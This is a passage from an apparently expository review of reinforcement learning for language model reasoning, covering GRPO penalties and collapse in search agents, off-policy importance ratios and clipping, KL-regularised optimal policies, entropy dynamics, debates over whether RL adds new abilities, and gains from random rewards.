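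Penalising wrong responses can also make correct ones more likely. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties in training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correct responses to some problems gained less probability. The researchers therefore tried to remove only the harmful part of the penalties. Their method uses the model's internal activations to estimate how much penalising each token of a wrong response would lower the probability of the correct responses to the same problem, and it reduces the penalty on the tokens that would lower it most. In the problem about primes, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs.

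With this change, the correct responses gained more in all three models, and more than when the researchers exempted the same number of random tokens. Across five combinations of model and training data, average accuracy on five benchmarks was a modest 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO. The largest gain, in a 3-billion-parameter model, came from solving six more problems on two small tests, while scores fell on two of the three larger tests. Displacement clearly happens in single updates, but these results don't show that it reduces accuracy much in ordinary mathematics training.

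### Collapse in search agents

The damage appears to be much greater when a model searches for information over several turns. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer factual questions by querying a search engine. Other teams had reported that GRPO often fails in this setting, with the reward suddenly dropping to zero. In the new experiments, GRPO failed within 300 steps in all four models, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters.

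The log-probability of correct responses began to decline well before the reward did. It stayed flat until about step 60, then declined slowly until about step 120, while the reward rose throughout. After that, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training collapsed. When the researchers repeated the single-update test on models from steps 120 to 140, correct responses lost probability in more than half of the problems.

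A search agent's first action is usually a query, and a good query can still lead to a wrong answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. Training still penalised these searches because the final answer was wrong. The probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second, and eventually the model began to produce nonsense as its first action. This is the credit-assignment problem from the previous section, and here the penalties can destroy a skill that the model needs in every response.

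The decline may also accelerate as it continues, because improbable tokens cause larger updates. As responses become less probable, penalties on wrong ones affect similar correct ones more. Search results add to this because the model didn't write them, and the words it writes next become less probable with each round of search.

Deng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that resists such declines. It applies only to responses with an advantage of zero or more. If the total log-probability of an action falls, the term penalises the tokens that caused the fall. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.350, the best GRPO had achieved before collapsing, to 0.480.

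This is good evidence that keeping good responses probable stabilises training. It's weaker evidence that displacement starts the collapse, because the added term also limits how far each update can move the model, which might help whatever the cause. Other researchers have blamed the collapse on small differences between the programs that generate responses and those that train the model on them. Deng and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO on the same task.

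### Choosing what to penalise

*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes wrong responses strongly but protects the steps they share with correct ones. It finds the main directions in which the model's internal activations vary across tokens in correct responses, then measures how much of the activation for each token in a wrong response lies outside those directions. Tokens that closely resemble those in correct responses get a smaller penalty, and unusual ones get the full penalty.

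They compared this with GRPO and with the weighted method of Zhu and colleagues. These are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Weighted | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

The weighted method easily beat GRPO in two of the three models, so its success wasn't limited to the original experiments. In programming tests with Qwen3-4B, it beat GRPO on two of three benchmarks, but on the third, LiveCodeBench, it averaged 32.8%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 43.2% for ResRL. Lin and colleagues attribute the weighted method's weaker results to penalties for steps that correct and wrong responses share. But ResRL also adjusts the reward for length, so its lead may not come entirely from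 sparing those steps.

Near-misses may cause displacement, but Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that these are the most useful wrong responses. They trained a model with GRPO to write convincing wrong solutions, rewarding it for an incorrect answer, a proper format and reasoning that a reward model rated highly. In one case, the reward model scored a wrong solution 3.34 and a correct one 3.21. Di and colleagues then used the wrong solutions as the rejected examples in DPO, on models already trained with reinforcement learning.

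The average score over seven benchmarks rose by about half a point in two Qwen models and a quarter of a point in a Llama model. These gains are small, but the alternatives did worse. Using the models' ordinary wrong responses as the rejected examples lowered the average in all three models, by about four points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ordinary wrong responses mostly contained plain logical errors, whereas the convincing ones more often applied a wrong fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument.

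The two findings are compatible. DPO pairs each wrong solution with a correct one, and the update depends on the difference between them. If the two solutions share most of their steps, the updates to those steps mostly cancel out, and the remaining update is concentrated on the mistake. The correct solution may gain little probability, but the model can still get better at avoiding the mistake. Displacement is therefore a problem when it destroys something the model needs, as it did in the search agents, and less of one when the probability moves to other correct responses.

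### Importance ratios and clipping

The wrong responses in GRPO discussed so far come from the model being trained, or from a very recent version of it. In practice, developers often train on responses from older versions. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so they make several updates from each batch, and large systems generate new responses while still training on earlier ones. A coding or web-browsing task may also take minutes or hours to score, and the model may be updated in the meantime.

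An old response has the wrong weight in the average, because the current model might produce it more or less often than the old one did. The importance ratio corrects for this:

importance ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that sampled it

If a response had a probability of 4% when it was sampled and now has 2%, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.5, so the update should count that response half as much. Multiplying each response's update by this ratio gives the correct gradient on average.

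The trouble is that the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the product is about 21,000. If each has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004. A few responses can therefore dominate a batch while the rest hardly count. PPO and GRPO avoid this by using a separate ratio for each token, which is no longer an exact correction, and by limiting its effect. For a token with advantage A, they maximise the smaller of two quantities:

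ratio × A, and (ratio limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε) × A

This is called clipping, and ε is often 0.2. Its effect depends on the sign of the advantage. For a token that had a probability of 50% when it was sampled:

| Current probability | Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | Reinforced, with weight 0.6 | No update |
| 50% | 1 | Reinforced, with weight 1 | Suppressed, with weight 1 |
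| 70% | 1.4 | No update | Suppressed, with weight 1.4 |

Reinforcement stops once the token's probability exceeds 60%, and suppression stops once it drops below 40%. Clipping doesn't apply if the probability has moved in the unintended direction, so the update can still correct it. Updates on other tokens can still push the probability past these limits. The limits are also reset for each batch based on the new probability, so ten batches that each reduce a token's probability by 20% leave it at about a tenth of its original value.

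According to *ASymPO* (2026), dividing a token's current probability by its probability at sampling also helps balance reinforcement and suppression. The advantages in a group add up to zero, which should balance the two, but without this ratio, a response's contribution to the training loss also depends on how improbable its tokens currently are. One side can then outweigh the other and make training unstable.

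### Why old mistakes are dangerous

When a model trains on fresh samples, suppression of a wrong response fades by itself, because training penalises the response less often as the model produces it less often. Training on an old batch keeps penalising the response at the same rate, however rarely the model now produces it.

Suppose a wrong response had a probability of 15% when the batch was sampled, and has an advantage of −1. With a separate logit for each response and a step size of 1, its own samples change its logit by the following amounts, averaged over all samples:

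| Current probability | Fresh samples | Old samples, no ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| 0.01% | −0.0001 | −0.15 |

With old samples, the push against a wrong response gets slightly stronger as the response becomes less likely, and it never stops. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trace this to the training objective in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. The objective for correct responses is highest when the model produces them as often as they occur in the batch, so there is a point at which to stop. But the objective for wrong responses keeps improving as their log-probability falls, which has no lower limit. The parameters that change to lower it also affect everything else the model writes.

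Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, using 16 responses per problem generated in advance. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first but then made it much worse, and by the end most of its responses lacked the phrase that should introduce the answer. PPO stayed stable but made little progress, because most of the data soon fell outside the clipping range. DPO performed better than both.

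Their own method always gives correct responses full weight, so the model can quickly learn a good response even if it rarely produces it. A wrong response's weight is the importance ratio of the whole response, capped at 1. In the example, a wrong response whose probability has dropped from 15% to 1% gets a weight of 0.07, which reduces the push from −0.15 to −0.01, the same as with fresh samples. This method reached the highest accuracy of the four. It also did much better than training on correct responses alone, so old wrong responses were useful when their weight could fall as they became less likely.

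### How much should old mistakes count?

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between correct and wrong responses, either by choosing the data or by changing the baseline. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was highest when correct responses made up 10% to 20% of the total weight. For a batch that is half correct, with rewards of 1 and −1, this means a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, although the average reward is 0. The weighted method of Zhu and colleagues produces a similar balance. It gives correct responses a tenth of the usual advantage, so they have about 15% of the weight if the model solves 63% of the problems.

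In a related experiment, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, versus 75.4% with ordinary sampling. The method worked less well early in training on MATH, where correct responses were scarce and each one was valuable.

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) seem to give the opposite advice. They study REINFORCE on old samples with no importance ratio, and conclude that the baseline should be lower than the average reward of the model that produced the samples, which gives reinforcement more weight than suppression. They argue that a model has less to learn from another model's mistakes, since it might never have made them.

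With fresh samples, the baseline doesn't affect the average update, but with old ones it determines where training ends. Arnal and colleagues derive the end point for a model with a separate logit for each response. Applied to the four-response example, where B and D are correct and the average reward is 0.35, their formula gives:

| Baseline | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
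| −1 | 37% | 44% | 11% | 7% |
| 0 | 0 | 86% | 0 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A higher baseline removes more responses, and in this example the rarer correct answer disappears well before the baseline reaches 0.35. Once the baseline reaches the average reward, training generally ends with a single response. Above the average reward, the result can depend on the starting point, and with a baseline of 0.7, some starting points lead to the wrong answer C every time.

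Developers normally collect new samples after a while and start another round of training. Arnal and colleagues prove that if the baseline stays below the average reward, each round ends with an expected reward at least as high as before. If the baseline is low enough, repeated rounds lead to the best reward, but a very low baseline slows progress. They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and report that the results support using a low baseline.

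A low baseline helps because it keeps the model close to the one that produced the data. Lowering the baseline by some amount raises every advantage by the same amount, which is equivalent to adding a term that imitates all the old responses, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) makes this point, and Le Roux and colleagues reach the same result. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) describe this imitation term as a form of pessimism, a standard technique in reinforcement learning from fixed data, because it keeps the model from relying on responses that the data barely covers.

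The advice differs because the methods differ. Le Roux and colleagues can emphasise mistakes because the ratio weakens each penalty as the response becomes rare. Nothing in Arnal and colleagues' method weakens the penalties this way, so they have to keep them small from the start. In an outside comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found mixed results for the low baseline. On old data, it averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored nine points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but about four points lower on the much harder AIME 2025.

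A KL penalty can also make suppression stop. In a version that Cao and colleagues consider, the penalty lowers a response's reward if the response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and raises the reward if it has become less probable. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the probability has changed. The baseline is the average of these adjusted rewards. At the best policy for this objective, all responses have the same adjusted reward, so every advantage is zero and the update vanishes, whichever model produced the samples. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, this happens when the probability of a wrong response relative to a correct one is about 22,000 times lower than in the reference model. Cao and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, the update leaves the best policy unchanged only if it uses importance ratios for whole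 responses, which add noise.

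## Does reinforcement add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

With a KL penalty, training has a definite end point, and its formula can be derived in a short calculation. Training to that point filters the model's existing responses, so that good ones keep their old proportions relative to one another and bad ones become rarer. Real training runs usually narrow a model's range of responses further. Since 2025, researchers have also disagreed about whether such runs teach a model to do anything it couldn't do before.

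### The ideal result is a filter

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

Σ P(y) × reward(y) − β × Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / P₀(y))

Here P₀(y) is the reference model's probability for response y, and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best policy by adding a multiplier λ, which makes the probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative for each response to zero:

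reward(y) − β × (log(P(y) / P₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for P(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all responses into one constant Z, gives:

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov derived a policy of this form in control theory in 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Under the ideal policy, responses with equal rewards have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. In the four-response example, B and D are both correct, and B is six times as probable as D both before training and under the ideal policy, whatever the value of β. The table compares the ideal policy with the policy reached after six exact expected updates with a step size of 1 and no penalty. The two have about the same pass rate.

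| | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (correct) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 35% |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.5 | 15.5% | 68.5% | 4.6% | 11.4% | 80% |
| Six updates, no penalty | 13.6% | 74.9% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 79% |

The filter more than doubles D's probability, but the gradient updates lower it because they favour whichever correct response is already common. B ends up 18 times as probable as D.

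The penalty changes what training converges to but has little effect on the first updates, because its gradient is zero while the model still equals the reference. With β = 0.5, four exact updates raise the ratio of B to D from 6 to about 10. The ratio moves back towards 6 only much later, and a run may well stop before then.

A real network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then favours collapse onto a few correct responses. Suppose a network can represent only two policies. One gives varied responses, with a pass rate of 95% and a divergence of 1 from the reference model. The other always gives the same correct response, with a divergence of 10. With β = 0.1, the objective is 0.85 for the varied policy and 0 for the repetitive one. With β = 0.001, the values are 0.949 and 0.99, so the repetitive policy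 scores higher.

The formula allows training to add abilities, even though it only multiplies probabilities that the model already has. With β = 0.001, it multiplies the odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, so a correct response could be extremely improbable in the reference model and still dominate the ideal policy. Only a probability of exactly zero rules a response out, and a softmax never gives one. In practice, training is limited because it has to sample a good response before it can reinforce it.

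### Why entropy falls

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) differentiates the formula for entropy and obtains a simple identity:

rate of change of entropy = −covariance of log P(y) with the rate of change of log P(y)

Entropy falls when the responses that are already probable grow by the largest percentages, because log P(y) and its rate of change then have a positive covariance over the model's own responses. Under natural policy gradient, that rate of change is proportional to the advantage, so entropy falls when probable responses tend to have high advantages. The ordinary policy gradient update also multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, which gives common responses even more influence.

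In the four-response example, the most probable response is wrong, so the first expected update raises entropy slightly, from 1.65 to 1.68 bits. B then becomes the most probable response, and after six updates entropy is down to 1.17 bits. Entropy can therefore rise while training makes a model's most probable wrong responses less likely, and it falls once the most probable response is correct.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates how an update to a single token changes entropy. The change depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the token's probability is above e⁻ᴴ, where H is the entropy at that position in natural-log units. If the model is choosing evenly among 20 tokens, this threshold is 5%.

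| | Token above the threshold | Token below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Most sampled tokens are probable ones, so reinforcing correct responses mostly sharpens the model's predictions, and suppressing wrong ones mostly flattens them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also concludes, from theory and experiment, that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy loss. This fits the earlier finding that training on correct responses alone reduces entropy quickly.

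The covariance account is harder to use for measuring entropy changes. Hao and colleagues compared an earlier covariance-based estimate with the actual entropy changes during GRPO training in three models. The rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. The covariance identity is exact, but the earlier estimate assumed that entropy was uniform across the prompts in a batch, which is seldom true.

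### Attempts to keep entropy up

The easiest remedy is to change the clipping limits. With the usual upper limit of 20%, reinforcement can't raise a token's probability from 1% to much more than 1.2% in one batch. This mostly restrains improbable tokens in correct responses, which are the ones that would add variety. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the upper limit raised to 28%, and entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount, which lets suppression go further, produced the worst collapse of all the settings they tried. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports effects in the same directions from removing each limit.

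In Jin and colleagues' experiments with the usual limits, making more updates from each batch made entropy fall faster. The extra updates raised the reward on training problems, but they improved average accuracy on the mathematics tests by less than one percentage point and lowered pass@64. Less varied training data also lowered entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000.

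Some methods act on particular tokens. Clip-Cov, for example, restricts updates on tokens whose log-probability and advantage covary most strongly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends it but describes a run in which responses became very short anyway. Other methods give larger advantages to tokens where entropy is high. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up a collapse in entropy, because it amplifies entropy changes, in either direction, at the positions where they are largest.

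It is less clear how much keeping entropy high helps performance. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped too low. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed, so a model doesn't have to give up variety to become more accurate. But across their trained models, entropy was a poor guide to average accuracy on most benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.42 on AIME 2024, between −0.15 and 0.09 on four other mathematics tests, and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench. Entropy was somewhat more informative about pass@64, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59 on the mathematics tests, which makes sense because variety helps most when a model has many attempts.

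*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports newer results that agree with this. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a method that drove entropy almost to zero early in training still scored 71.0% on MATH500. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of the methods compared at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its MATH500 score dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses ran into the length limit and no longer contained an answer in the required form.

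### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute over new abilities with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared pretrained models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave both models in each pair the same prompts, without worked examples, and compared their pass@k scores for k in the hundreds or more.

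The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts, k, grew and then overtook them on every benchmark. With the 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. A model trained with DAPO led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at k = 1 but lost that lead as k grew. Results in programming and visual reasoning followed the same pattern. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 declined.

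Lucky guesses could produce this result, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where a solution must pass every test.

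They also looked for solutions that only the trained model could find. On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's responses a high average probability per token, which suggests that it could easily have produced them itself. This last piece of evidence is weak because it covers only two problems, and because an average over a long response can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would almost never choose. DAPO did promote a few such tokens in the comparison of next-token probabilities described earlier.

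Obvious adjustments didn't remove the effect. Yue and colleagues sampled from the trained model at a higher temperature, which restores entropy by making unlikely tokens more common, but it still fell behind the base model. Sampling 32 responses per prompt in training instead of 8 helped slightly. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek R1 beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new reasoning patterns, whereas current reinforcement learning only makes existing ones easier to sample.

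Others have since found the same crossover. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and other models on about 40,000 problems. Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps, while pass@1 kept improving.

### What pass@256 measures

Pass@256 is very sensitive to changes in small pass rates but barely changes once the pass rate is large. A problem with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@256 of 92%. If training lowers the pass rate to 0.1%, pass@256 drops to 23%, but if training raises it to 90%, pass@256 gains only about 8 points.

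*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in average pass@256 doesn't show that the model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in 8 samples, its estimated pass rate is high enough to make pass@256 practically 100%. Standard training spends most of its updates on problems with at least one success. These updates can't improve pass@256 on those problems, but they can lower it on others by making the model's outputs less varied.

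To look for hidden gains, researchers tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model began to solve some of them, mostly early in training, but as training continued it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before. Chance contributes to both the gains and the losses, since a problem with a true pass rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts.

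A second experiment gives firmer evidence. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all 8 responses were wrong, so every update was a penalty. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Their full method, which mostly ignores problems the model already solves, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. But that gain is only three problems out of 30, and on three larger benchmarks the method stayed within 0.4 points of the base model. The method avoids most of the narrowing, but there is only weak evidence that it expands what the model can solve.

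Much of the narrowing also comes after pass@1 has almost stopped improving. Between the 5th and 20th pass over the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The losses are concentrated in problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls these boundary prompts and explains that the model can settle on a wrong answer during training before it samples a rare correct one.

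This objection mainly affects how to interpret Yue and colleagues' results. Given many attempts, their trained models solved fewer problems than the base models, which matters to anyone who can easily check many answers. But coverage can shrink overall while a model learns to solve some problems it couldn't before.

### Starting from almost zero

If training only concentrates existing abilities, it should fail on tasks where the base model never succeeds. Several studies report that training can succeed on such tasks. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training, reported gains on puzzles that its base model solved poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a family of programming puzzles, none of which it fully solved in 128 attempts per problem. After training in stages, the model solved all 100 test problems. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025)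 used mazes to train a model that works with images. The base model never solved the longer mazes in 512 attempts, but after training it solved about 10% of those with two turns.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long runs that stalled or suddenly got worse, then recovered after the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one and reset the optimiser. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, with such replacements, each round's ideal policy is the previous one multiplied by exp(reward / β), so k rounds have the same end point as a single round with penalty weight β/k. The preference for high-reward responses therefore gets stronger with each round, which lets responses that were once very rare become common.

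These studies show that the base model couldn't solve the problems within a given sampling budget, but they provide little evidence of what training added. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe could check what it added in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) because they created the whole task. They pretrained a small transformer on an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens. For harder problems, applying the known rules one at a time took too many tokens.

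On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. The trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine rules into single steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a". These valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. The model later reused them in new problems.

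Rejection sampling improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. It copies every step of a successful response, whereas GRPO also suppresses steps that are more common in failures.

The task makes the gain look larger than it might otherwise, because the pretrained model could already reach the answer, but only by a route too long for the limit. The shortcuts were new, though, and had never appeared as single steps in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar change in Qwen3-4B when they trained it to simplify Boolean circuits.

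### Combining familiar steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation consistent with both views. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 44,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is about 2%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 21% of the time. Training has then only sharpened the model's ability to do the individual steps, but the model now regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before.

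Whether a model can also learn to combine skills seems to depend on whether its training requires combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and tested them on problems that needed two of those skills. Accuracy often exceeded 69% on the separate skills, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to the combined problems. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

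*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems, where the answer to the first is needed for the second, and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary training, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle new expression structures and more numbers than they had practised with, but they stayed weak on some structures that were no deeper than ones they had mastered.

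### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, and the results vary even among small models. Bangera and Gupta found no narrowing in their 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of about three of the 128 problems tested. They take this as proof that the knowledge was there from the start, but their first checkpoint had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that training made little difference to a model that could already solve nearly all the problems, but it is weak evidence about harder tasks.

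*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test, applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. Part of the early rise may come from the model learning to finish its answers and present them in the required format. Chen and colleagues found that their base model scored higher on every benchmark when they relaxed the rule about where the answer must appear.

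Size made a clear difference. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached 72% after 5,200. Tang and colleagues write that pretraining sets a rigid upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve, but their experiments don't test this because they didn't vary the contents of the pretraining data.

Frontier systems in 2026 have solved open mathematical problems, so a complete AI system can produce solutions that were not in its training text. It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed, because these systems also depend on larger pretrained models and may search through many attempts. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to test the pretrained model with the same tools and number of attempts. Outside researchers can't do this without access to that model.

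Small models are still useful for studying mechanisms, such as how a model builds shortcuts from rules it already knows, but results from them can't show the limits of systems trained on far more problems with far more compute. A 7-billion-parameter model that learns nothing new from 7,500 competition problems has had little opportunity to do so. Even a model that fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts (a pass@1024 of zero) might solve it once in a million attempts, or might never solve it.

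## How can random rewards improve a model?

Training sometimes raises a model's score even when the rewards are unrelated to the quality of its responses. Researchers saw this in machine translation several years before they saw it in mathematics. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) used REINFORCE to train a German-to-English system. They measured its quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. The score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 when they rewarded good translations, and to 30.72 when they gave every translation a reward of 1.

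### How a constant reward sharpens a distribution

With a constant reward and no baseline, every update reinforces whatever the model has just sampled. Averaged over samples, the changes to each logit cancel out, as they should when no response is better than another, but each update still changes the model.

Suppose a model gives two responses with equal probability, and either one earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the sampled response's logit rises by 0.5 and the other's falls by 0.5, so their probabilities become 73% and 27%. Each response is equally likely to be sampled, so the average probability of each stays at 50%. But entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.84 bits whichever response is sampled. In the four-response example, one update with a constant reward leaves the average probabilities within about one percentage point of their starting values, while average entropy falls from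 1.65 to 1.50 bits.

Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. They applied one update with a constant reward to each of 10,000 next-token distributions from a real translation model, and average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. In the full system, training with the real reward lowered average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82.

Other results also gave reason to doubt that the real reward had much effect. In simulations, training made the correct token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Subtracting a baseline that brought the average reward to zero stopped the system from learning, although a baseline normally speeds up learning.

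Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison in two situations. In one, the system trained on the same kind of text it had already learned from. In the other, it had to adapt to a new kind. These are the BLEU scores:

| Training | Familiar text | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
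| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Real reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Real reward, average subtracted | 34.40 | 24.53 |

On the new text, the constant reward sharpened the model's predictions more than any other method but didn't improve its translations. With a smaller learning rate, it raised the score by about 0.09 BLEU. On familiar text, even the real reward improved the model little, which may be why a constant reward matched it in the earlier experiment. These results make sharpening an unlikely explanation for large improvements.

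### Coin flips on mathematics problems

Under GRPO, a constant reward produces no update, but random rewards do, because they differ within a group. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several kinds of reward, including a coin flip for each response. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

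| A response earns a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer is the one the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding mostly correct responses doesn't explain why the coin flips worked. If most of the responses they rewarded were correct, most of the ones they penalised were too, and the two effects cancel out on average.

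Models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, gained little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains nearly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models. Rewards other than the true one changed its score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points, so the largest gain was little more than one problem out of 30.

Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards strengthened the model's existing habit of writing code. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained Python, although it couldn't run programs and had to predict their output itself. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training, 95.6% of its solutions contained code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the actual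 gain.

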